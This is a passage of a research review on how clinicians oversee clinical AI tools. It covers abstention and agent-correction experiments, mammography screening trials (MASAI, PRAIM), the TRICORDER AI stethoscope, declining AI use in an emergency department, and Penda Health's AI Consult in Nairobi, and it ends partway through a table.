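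The experiment included 259 clinicians from nine US states. Patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians made a separate treatment decision for each condition. They reviewed three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of those six included at least one AI prediction that was likely to mislead them.

The researchers randomly chose 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, the software replaced the misleading predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". The table shows how the clinicians did on the conditions for which the software's prediction was misleading.

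| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The misleading prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI was abstaining | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Having the AI abstain removed nearly all of the unneeded treatment that its wrong predictions had added, but none of the missed treatment they had added. Clinicians missed 31 of every 100 needed treatments when they worked without AI and 42 when the AI abstained. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may be the more harmful mistake, since a patient with untreated pneumonia can deteriorate quickly.

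The most likely explanation is that many clinicians read a missing prediction as a "no", even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't indicate whether the AI rated the condition as present. Alternatively, the predictions they could see may have drawn their attention away from the hidden conditions. They can't simply have forgotten those conditions, because the survey asked them to rate the likelihood of all three for every patient.

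Experience with AI tools may reduce the problem. The rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with abstention than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but only 2 points higher among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience may not be the cause. With abstention, nurse practitioners and physician assistants regained 13 of the 18 points of accuracy they had lost to wrong predictions, while physicians regained only 2 of 10. These subgroup comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that abstention could be more useful in a clinic without a doctor than in a hospital with many.

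A real system would probably do worse than this one, because the researchers used the right answers to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. Hospital software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would still show wrong predictions made with high confidence and would hide more correct ones.

### Correcting an AI agent partway through a case

An AI agent carries out a series of steps, so an early mistake can affect later ones. For example, an agent helping manage a patient's hospital stay might order tests on Monday, suggest a drug on Tuesday, and propose discharge on Thursday. If a clinician spots a mistake on Monday, the agent has to recover from it and avoid repeating it.

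*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI systems recover from serious errors by replaying 300 past or published cases, most of them involving heart patients in hospital. At each point, the systems saw only the evidence available by then. When a system made its first serious error, the researchers froze the case and continued it from there in four ways: with no feedback, with a bare instruction to reconsider a rejected decision, with a structured correction, and with the same correction in ordinary prose. The corrections explained what was wrong, what the system should do instead, and why.

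Clinicians then rated 150 of these errors and what followed, without knowing which feedback the system had received. With no feedback, the original error was gone at the next decision in 24.0% of cases. A rejection alone made almost no difference (24.8%), but the structured correction raised the figure to 73.6% and the prose version raised it to 72.6%.

Rejecting an unsafe drug order can still protect the patient at that moment. But the agent got no information about what was wrong, so its next decision usually contained the same mistake. A hospital that gives reviewers only "approve" and "reject" buttons should expect many errors to recur.

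Structured corrections also made new problems more common. Within the next two decisions, a new and potentially harmful problem appeared in 30.2% of cases after a structured correction, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection and 16.0% with no feedback. Only 39.6% of the corrected cases ended in what Chen and colleagues call a safe recovery, meaning that the error was gone, a defensible decision had replaced it, and no new potentially harmful problem had appeared.

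Outdated guidance may be part of the reason. Suppose a doctor tells an agent on Monday to give a drug that removes excess fluid, and Tuesday's blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. The correction was right when the doctor wrote it, but the agent may keep following it after the test. Claims that the latest evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13% after a rejection, so outdated guidance can explain only part of the increase. A system that changes its plan also has more chances to make a new mistake than one that repeats the old plan.

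The experiment measured how AI systems respond to good feedback, and it provides little evidence about whether busy doctors would give it. A model drafted the corrections, and the clinicians rated 72% of them as clinically valid. An AI judge picked out the original errors, and the clinicians confirmed only 84 out of 150. Among those 84, the advantage of a structured correction over a rejection was slightly larger, at 54 points. The clinicians often disagreed about what counted as harmful, and no patient received any of this care.

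Correcting an agent takes far more skill and time than vetoing it, because the reviewer needs to know the right answer, write it down, and check the case again when new results arrive. A clinic that adopted an agent because it had no specialist may not be able to provide that skill or time.

### Noticing that the tool has failed

A reviewer may correct some wrong answers without realising that the tool has broken down. In the heart-sound experiment, only 12.5% of the physicians said unprompted that the AI had become worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. Neely reports that the researchers recommend monitoring by the organisation, which can look for patterns across thousands of decisions that no individual reviewer sees.

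Checking a small random sample could reveal a large fall in an AI's reliability. Suppose an expert checks 20 randomly chosen outputs from an AI that is normally right 90% of the time, and the hospital investigates if six or more are wrong. If the AI is working normally, this rule gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. If its reliability has fallen to 60%, the rule detects the problem about 87% of the time, but it would detect a fall to 80% only about one time in five. To detect smaller declines more reliably, the hospital would need larger samples or would have to combine several weeks of checks.

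Like any audit, this comes too late to help the patients in the sample, and it needs an expert to identify which of the 20 outputs were wrong.

### What aviation does

Pilots have supervised automated systems for decades. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of doctors and flight safety specialists, suggests practices that medicine might borrow from aviation. It argues by analogy and has no data on whether those practices would help clinicians catch AI errors.

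Airlines ask pilots to measure and record figures such as altitude and remaining fuel at regular intervals, then compare them with the flight plan. This keeps them involved while the automation flies the aircraft. A doctor might similarly note the patient's kidney function and current drugs before approving an AI-drafted reply about medication. If pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they do.

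Pilots also practise for failures. EU rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Ong and colleagues propose similar exercises in which clinicians work with an AI that goes wrong and discuss afterwards when they should have overridden it. They also suggest unannounced breaks from AI and a minimum amount of work without it, which would give the hospital a baseline to compare with assisted work.

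Simulated failures would be the easiest of these ideas to test, because a hospital could measure what share of planted errors doctors catch before and after the training. The exercises would have to include subtle mistakes, such as a fluent draft with the wrong dose, because a drill in which the software crashes or produces nonsense would teach doctors little about catching them.

Training has not solved the problem in aviation either. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed, not realising they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed at San Francisco. Medicine also lacks some of aviation's advantages. Patients vary more than aircraft do, and health care has no equally well-funded central safety system. Pilots must not use an automatic landing system beyond its certified limits, such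 as a maximum crosswind, but doctors have no equivalent limits for when to stop relying on an LLM.

### The remedies compared

The experiments used different tasks and comparisons, so the sizes of the effects below can't be ranked against one another.

| Remedy | Effect | Cost or side effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | 52% right, compared with 65% for AI first, when the AI was always wrong; 82% compared with 85% when it worked normally | About a minute per case; may reduce the benefit of good advice | Two small randomised experiments, neither of which favoured it |
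| Warning lights from other AI models | Scores 7.6 points higher | Three extra AI ratings per case; probably weaker against errors that models share | One randomised trial with planted errors |
| Step-by-step explanations | Accuracy 12.2 points higher than without AI | About three times as much text as a bare answer | One randomised experiment; little sign that they help catch errors |
| Lists of possible diagnoses | No significant gain | Radiologists followed wrong advice more often | The same experiment, with few wrong answers |
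| Abstaining when the AI is likely to be wrong | 55% of decisions correct, compared with 50% when clinicians saw the wrong prediction | 42% of needed treatments missed, compared with 31% without AI | One fairly large randomised experiment with unrealistically good abstention |
| Rejecting an agent's decision without a reason | 24.8% of errors fixed, compared with 24.0% with no feedback | The same error usually returns | Replayed cases, with 150 errors rated by clinicians |
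| Giving an agent a detailed correction | 73.6% of errors fixed | New potentially harmful problems in 30.2% of cases; the reviewer must know the right answer | The same replayed cases, with corrections drafted by AI |
| Regular expert checks of a sample | Could detect a large fall in reliability | Expert time; too late for the patients already treated | Arithmetic only |
| Failure drills and breaks from AI | Unknown | Staff time | Analogy with aviation |

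## Trials and usage records from screening programmes, general practices and hospitals

Most of the experiments described so far used written cases or old scans, and the researchers made sure that clinicians had the AI's answer. In ordinary care, doctors may not open the tool, and a mistake that nobody catches can harm a patient. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that the evidence that AI helps is strongest for reading images in colonoscopy and breast screening. The breast screening studies are very large.

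### Two ways to combine AI with radiologists

In the Swedish and German screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The work is repetitive, since they find cancer in only about six of every 1,000 women, and radiologists are scarce. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data showing that, even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

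The Swedish MASAI trial used AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University.

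At least one radiologist read every scan, but AI usually took the place of the second. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44%. Using one radiologist instead of two halves the work on a scan, so a 44% cut implies that about 88% of scans had a single reader.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Germany's PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites and kept both radiologists. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, so they saw the tag before reading the scan. For scans it rated highly suspicious, it showed nothing until the radiologist had reached a decision. If the radiologist judged the scan unsuspicious, the software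 then showed an alert with the worrying area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. The software gave no opinion on the scans in between.

As is usual in Germany, a scan that either radiologist found suspicious went to a consensus conference, where at least three radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
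|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not yet reported | Not yet reported |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Not yet reported | Not yet reported |

The MASAI recall figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The PRAIM figures are statistically adjusted.

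An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. Some of these cancers grow after the scan, but others were already visible on it, so a rise would suggest that AI-supported reading was missing more. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) tested whether the rate with AI was at most 20% above the standard rate. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading passed the test narrowly, because the upper limit of 18% was just under 20%, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

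The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from fewer cancers appearing afterwards. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

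Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to needless treatment. In MASAI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other 1.2 were either cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening round, in which case finding them early may help, or cancers that would never have caused harm.

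The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since slow-growing cancers can have the same features. Gommers and colleagues report that the AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, including 75 invasive ones compared with 89 in the comparison group. A drop in cancers at the next screening round would be better evidence.

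The same question applies more strongly to PRAIM. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always progress. Detected invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

#### How far to trust the PRAIM comparison

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer to read the scans the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer initially could not zoom in on all four images at once. This switching left too many suspicious scans in the comparison group.

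Eisemann and colleagues learned of the problem during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it. In the raw data, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it, but after adjustment the AI group had slightly fewer recalls. The adjustment also widened the gap in cancers found, from 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it to 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it.

PRAIM's adjustment is sensible, and a check using a placebo in place of the AI found almost no difference between the groups. But the margin of error was wide enough to hide a bias of about 10%, and some of PRAIM's authors are affiliated with Vara, which makes the software. MASAI is stronger evidence that AI support finds more cancers, and PRAIM's finding that it does so without more recalls is less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

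### What the human readers and the alerts each contributed

The PRAIM alerts were rare, unlike the thirty trivial drug warnings a clinician might click through in a shift. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts among the 260,739 women in the AI group, or about one for every 117 women, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis.

Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. The consensus conferences recalled 541 of the women with accepted alerts, and 204 of those recalled had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably a little too strong, because only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer for 59% of the women in the AI group, and the other might have flagged the scan anyway. But 204 cancers are about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alerts could explain most of the increase.

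Here the AI was checking the radiologist. The radiologists also checked the AI when they read scans it had tagged normal, but there were far fewer cancers to find in those scans. The AI group included 154,891 of them, from which radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers.

Reading these scans corrected 20 wrong "normal" results but replaced 1,885 correct ones with needless recalls, so it did harm by the simple error formula. But a missed cancer is far worse than a needless recall, and only 82 of the recalled women had a biopsy. On these figures, reading the scans is worthwhile if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as a needless recall, leaving aside the radiologists' time. One radiologist would need about 1,680 hours to read all the scans at the average of 39 seconds each, or 84 hours for each cancer found.

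Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the AI tagged normal. Compared with reading without AI, screening would have found 16.7% more cancers (the actual study found 17.6% more), and recalls would have been 15% lower. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%. The calculation can't show how radiologists would behave if they read only the harder scans.

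The tag also seems to have changed how closely radiologists looked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with no AI classification. Clear scans are quicker to read anyway, so the tag may not explain the whole difference. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias may even be useful here, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The same bias would make them less likely to notice a cancer that the software had missed.

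### Why screening suits this kind of review

A screening radiologist decides whether a woman needs more tests, so the software can make only two kinds of error: missing a cancer or raising a false alarm. Its makers can choose how often it raises an alert. Vara used one model, tuned to miss few cancers, to tag scans as normal, and another, tuned to raise few false alarms, to issue alerts. A drafted reply to a patient, by contrast, can contain a wrong dose, an omission or a badly timed reassurance, and no single threshold controls all of these errors.

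A wrong recall also goes through several more checks before anyone treats the woman. The consensus conferences dismissed about half of the alerts that radiologists had accepted, and further tests found no cancer in most of the women who were recalled. These checks let a programme tolerate false alarms to catch more cancers. When a reply tells a parent not to worry, the doctor's approval may be the last check.

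Programmes can also estimate the software's error rate before using it, because they have years of old scans with known outcomes, but the estimate may not hold in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The system detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%, counting cancers that appeared over the next 39 months. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

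Trained readers probably help too. The PRAIM radiologists read mammograms routinely and were trained on the software's tags and alerts before using it. Neither study included untrained readers, so the two studies can't show how much the training mattered.

Most clinics never learn which approved outputs were wrong, but a screening programme can find out by counting interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds), without planting any errors. By the time the missed cancers come to light, however, the programme may be using a different model. Vara's software went through ten updates during PRAIM, including three changes to the AI models.

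The comparisons in these two studies show that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as two radiologists without it. They don't prove that radiologists make the AI safer, because neither study had a group in which AI read every scan alone.

### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

In TRICORDER, a trial of an AI stethoscope in British general practices, doctors had to decide to use the device each time, whereas screening software processes every mammogram automatically. The stethoscope recorded 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms produced yes-or-no results for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and heart valve disease.

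Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training and 109 to continue as usual. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the practices given AI stethoscopes was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). They also didn't diagnose more heart failure in the community, before it led to a hospital admission.

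The most likely explanation is that clinicians hardly used the AI stethoscopes. The 972 clinicians who tried the device recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each in a year. The British Heart Foundation, which helped fund the trial, reports that by the end 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it rarely. Kelshiker explains in Medcalf, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that the device added steps to appointments and did not connect well with electronic health records.

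#### Why the more impressive results are weaker evidence

The researchers also ran a per-protocol analysis, which compared patients whom doctors had actually examined using the device to similar patients at the other practices. The examined patients were diagnosed with heart failure at 2.33 times the rate of the comparison group, atrial fibrillation at 3.45 times and valve disease at 1.92 times. The BBC and the Guardian reported the trial as a success in August 2025, after a conference presentation based on this analysis.

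Randomisation makes the two groups of practices comparable, but the patients examined with the device can't be fairly compared with any other group. The TRICORDER protocol let doctors decide when to use the device, and a doctor is more likely to use a stethoscope when a patient is breathless.

Even if it had no effect, the device could appear to nearly triple detection of heart failure when used mostly on breathless patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients examined with it are breathless, compared with 20 of 100 patients of the same age in the comparison group. If doctors diagnose heart failure within a year in 10% of breathless patients and 1% of the others, the first group will have 8.2 diagnoses on average and the second 2.8.

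Researchers can adjust for age and recorded illnesses, but the doctor's reason for using the stethoscope may not be in the record. The result therefore depends on how similar the researchers could make the two groups, as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). Patients in the comparison group had seen a clinician in person at least once, but not necessarily for a heart examination. The analysis covered only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers couldn't link the others to their records.

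The randomised result provides a rough check on the larger per-protocol figures. The practices used the device on at most 1.8% of their 701,933 patients. If those patients had an average risk of heart failure and the device multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, total diagnoses would rise by about 2.4%, too little for the trial to detect reliably. But patients whose hearts doctors want to check are probably at higher risk. If their risk were three times the average, total diagnoses would rise by about 7%, well above the confidence interval's upper limit of 2%. So the device may have helped the people examined with it, but probably by less than the per-protocol figures suggest.

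### An emergency department where use fell during shifts

A study in a busy emergency department found a similar decline over a much shorter time. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a four-week evaluation of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several LLMs. The evaluation included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the AI. Yesil calls it a trial but does not say whether patients were randomly assigned to the units.

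Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs from the AI as clinically appropriate, but because the sample was small, the true share of inappropriate outputs could be about 5%. The researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with the AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening the system at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and about a 10% chance after eight.

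Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but doctors may also have more patients waiting later in a shift, or be finishing cases for which they have already consulted the tool. Fatigue during shifts also can't by itself explain why use fell over four weeks, unless the shifts became more tiring. Doctors may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new, or learned when it was worth opening. They were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests their use was partly deliberate.

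If fatigue is the main cause, the timing is unfortunate, because a tired doctor probably needs a second opinion more. Opening the tool automatically would solve the access problem but put more text in front of a doctor who has stopped reading it. The PRAIM design partly avoids this by interrupting the radiologist only when the software strongly disagrees.

### Does unreported oversight mean no oversight?

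Even if clinicians keep using a tool, someone needs to notice when it gets worse. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but no study reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent".

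That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A paper about a launch may come out before regular monitoring begins, or leave it out because it seems like routine administration. Someone else may also be responsible for the monitoring. In PRAIM, for example, the vendor monitored the AI's predictions live. This is a form of oversight, but it doesn't give clinicians control of it.

What we can infer from the lack of any mention of oversight depends on how often papers report it when it exists. Suppose half of all deployments have formal clinician oversight. If every paper about such a deployment mentioned it, the chance of finding no mention in 12 papers would be about 1 in 4,000. If only a third of those papers mentioned it, the chance would be about 11%. So the review is good evidence that clinician oversight is not both common and routinely reported, but it doesn't show whether oversight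 is uncommon or often unreported.

There is a little direct evidence that monitoring gets neglected. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments after the fact. At launch, the plans for monitoring the tools and the rules for stopping them were less complete than the paperwork on data protection and procurement. Two deployments are too few to generalise from, and the researchers did not test whether different raters would give the same scores. But the pattern is plausible, because a hospital usually has to complete procurement paperwork before it can buy software, but can start using it without a rule for when to stop.

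A reviewer could find out whether the 12 hospitals have real oversight by asking each one who receives error reports, when that person last reviewed them, and who can suspend the tool. A hospital that has real oversight should be able to answer quickly.

### Few studies follow the patient

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 studies of people and AI working together on health care tasks, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Results were positive in 121 of them (86%). Strong and colleagues warn against treating this as a success rate for patient care, because a "positive" result could mean faster work or greater acceptance by staff, and many of the studies took place in controlled settings.

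Diagnosis was the subject of 88 of the studies, and their most common main measure was accuracy. Even among the 26 treatment studies, only four judged the AI by patients' clinical outcomes in real care. Those outcomes were asthma attacks, deaths from sepsis, deaths after AI-assisted imaging of the heart's arteries, and complications of surgery planned with augmented reality.

Patients don't benefit from a more accurate diagnosis if they can't get treatment, or from earlier detection if the disease would never have harmed them. TRICORDER and MASAI are more informative than most of the literature because they counted diagnoses in whole groups of patients, including those whom the AI did not help. But neither has yet shown that patients live longer or feel better.

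There is also little evidence on whether human review adds anything to the AI. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 can't show whether the clinicians improved on the AI's answers or, like the pathologists in the lung trial, made them worse.

### What usage records can show

Software can record whether a clinician opened an output, how long it was on screen, and whether the clinician accepted, edited or rejected it. These records are cheap to collect, cover every case and reveal some problems that accuracy tests miss. The immediate problem in TRICORDER was that doctors weren't using the stethoscope, but without usage records the team might have concluded that it didn't work.

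Records can also prove that a doctor didn't check a draft properly, for example if the doctor approved 300 words after two seconds or without opening the patient's record. A longer viewing time doesn't prove that the doctor did check it, because a draft can stay on screen for two minutes while the doctor answers the phone.

The records also cannot show whether the clinician was right. PRAIM's radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. They dismissed about 219 cancers if cancer was as common among these women as among those whose alerts they accepted (19%). If every rejection was correct, they dismissed none and spared more than a thousand women further investigation. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out which is closer to the truth, but a cancer that appears in that time may not have been present when the radiologist rejected the alert.

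Surveys of clinicians' trust are no substitute for trials and usage records. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 used clinicians' own ratings and 17 observed their behaviour, for example by counting overrides. Only six tested whether clinicians relied on the AI when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong.

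## AI Consult in Nairobi, where clinicians decide and the AI checks them

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a mid-level practitioner with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes independently, often with no doctor to consult. In February 2024, Penda began using an LLM tool called AI Consult to check these officers' work. Researchers have since interviewed its users, audited its advice and tested it in a randomised trial. They examined both the quality of the advice and what clinicians did with it, which few studies of AI in ordinary care have done.

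### The first version worked on request

Penda had built simpler reminders into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that these reminders, together with other quality work, raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. But the reminders followed fixed rules and covered only a few common conditions, while a clinical officer might see a feverish baby, a pregnant woman and a man with chest pain in the same hour.

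Officers could get AI Consult's comments on any of these patients by pressing a button in the patient's record and choosing a type of feedback, which OpenAI's GPT-4o then generated. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Korom and colleagues put adoption higher, at about 60%, possibly because use kept rising until Penda replaced this version in January 2025.

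Obong'o and colleagues also spoke to 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers, to find out why clinicians did or didn't press the button. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is a weakness of any tool that works on request, because a clinician who is confident but wrong won't ask for help. Some staff had at first been afraid that the tool would replace them. Others complained about slow internet, or about advice to use drugs that weren't available in Kenya and tests that their clinics rarely did. The tool had also mistaken a local brand of cough syrup for an antibiotic.

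Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but an audit later showed that they usually didn't act on the advice.

### What the safety audit found

Penda's quality team first reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit with less reassuring results. Thirty Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, comparing the clinician's original notes, the AI's response and the final notes.

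The physicians found hallucinated content, meaning invented or clinically inaccurate statements, in 50 responses (3.4%). Some of these mistakes involved local context. The model read "FGC", which clinicians in Nairobi use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

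The physicians judged 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, mostly because the AI recommended an unsuitable drug or overlooked an important possible diagnosis. Fewer than half as many responses contained hallucinations. Penda's follow-up found that none of the potentially harmful advice had led to patient harm.

Penda's team found no unsafe advice in the 99 cases it could assess. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain none only about once in 3,000 tries, so chance can't explain the team's result. Penda's team and the physicians probably applied different standards, although they also reviewed different cases. Penda's team may have been too lenient with its own tool, but the physicians may also have been too strict. When the researchers re-examined the 37 responses that the physicians had called major safety concerns, they found that many were judgement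 calls, and one physician had contributed ten of them.

#### Did clinicians prefer the bad advice?

Clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of the audited visits. According to Agweyu and colleagues, they acted on 22% of the beneficial advice but 58% of the harmful advice. This looks alarming because it suggests that clinicians did worse than chance at telling good advice from bad.

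A habit of sticking to the original plan could produce much of the gap without any preference for bad advice. Suppose an officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and keeps the prescription regardless of the AI's response. If the AI approves it, the harmful advice counts as adopted because it appears in the final notes, but if the AI objects, the good advice counts as ignored. Most of the major concerns that the researchers re-examined were omissions of this kind, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes.

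Even so, the officers weren't a strong safeguard. They rejected only 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations, a catch rate of 42%.

### The second version runs in the background

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks every visit without waiting for a request. It reviews the notes as the officer works and shows one of three colours. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red marks a serious concern, and the officer must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing but can keep the original plan.

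Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. Njeri listened with a stethoscope, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The AI couldn't hear the murmur, but Njeri says that without the alert she would have sent the boy home.

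Penda's clinical and IT teams worked out the details by testing the tool themselves, collecting feedback from clinicians and watching them use it.

Penda first ran the AI check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back felt awkward. Penda changed the check to run when an officer finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on. In testing, if a red alert appeared while the officer was writing the next part, acknowledging it triggered a check of the unfinished text, which could produce another red alert. Engineers then stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks.

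Penda had to decide which problems were serious enough to interrupt clinicians with a red alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always qualified, because officers need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Initially, gaps in the patient's history did too. Those alerts were often reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required a much longer interview than the clinics normally had time for, so Penda relaxed the threshold. After feedback from clinicians, it also stopped the tool from requesting tests that the clinics couldn't do.

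The first design of AI Consult showed nothing when the check found no problems. Officers couldn't tell whether the check had finished, so they waited in case an alert was coming. Adding a green tick for these cases let them move on.

Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had slowed down badly because so many people were using it at once. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda also valued speed above the extra accuracy of slower reasoning models, because a better answer is of little use after the patient has gone to the pharmacy.

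Korom and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so nobody knows how much each one helped.

### The 2025 study found fewer errors

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits. For the clinicians without access, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown.

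Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the AI then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. They avoided one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the raters still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with AI Consult, compared with about 57% without it.

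The raters saw only the notes, so their ratings could exaggerate the benefit. An officer who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would look the same to them as one who never asked. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and their largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. Better record-keeping is a less convincing explanation for the fall in treatment errors, since both groups had to record the drugs they prescribed. Two physicians rating the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

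OpenAI supplied the model and paid for the study. It also selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the study's 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. OpenAI had an interest in the result, which it announced in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much that interest could affect the findings, and the researchers released their analysis code, but the findings still needed an independent test.

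In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the calls.

#### Visits left in red

To find out whether clinicians were acting on the alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last check of at least one part of the notes was red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the next check should turn yellow or green, but if they acknowledge the alert and change nothing, the visit counts as left in red.

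| | Clinicians with AI Consult | Clinicians without it |
|---|---|---|
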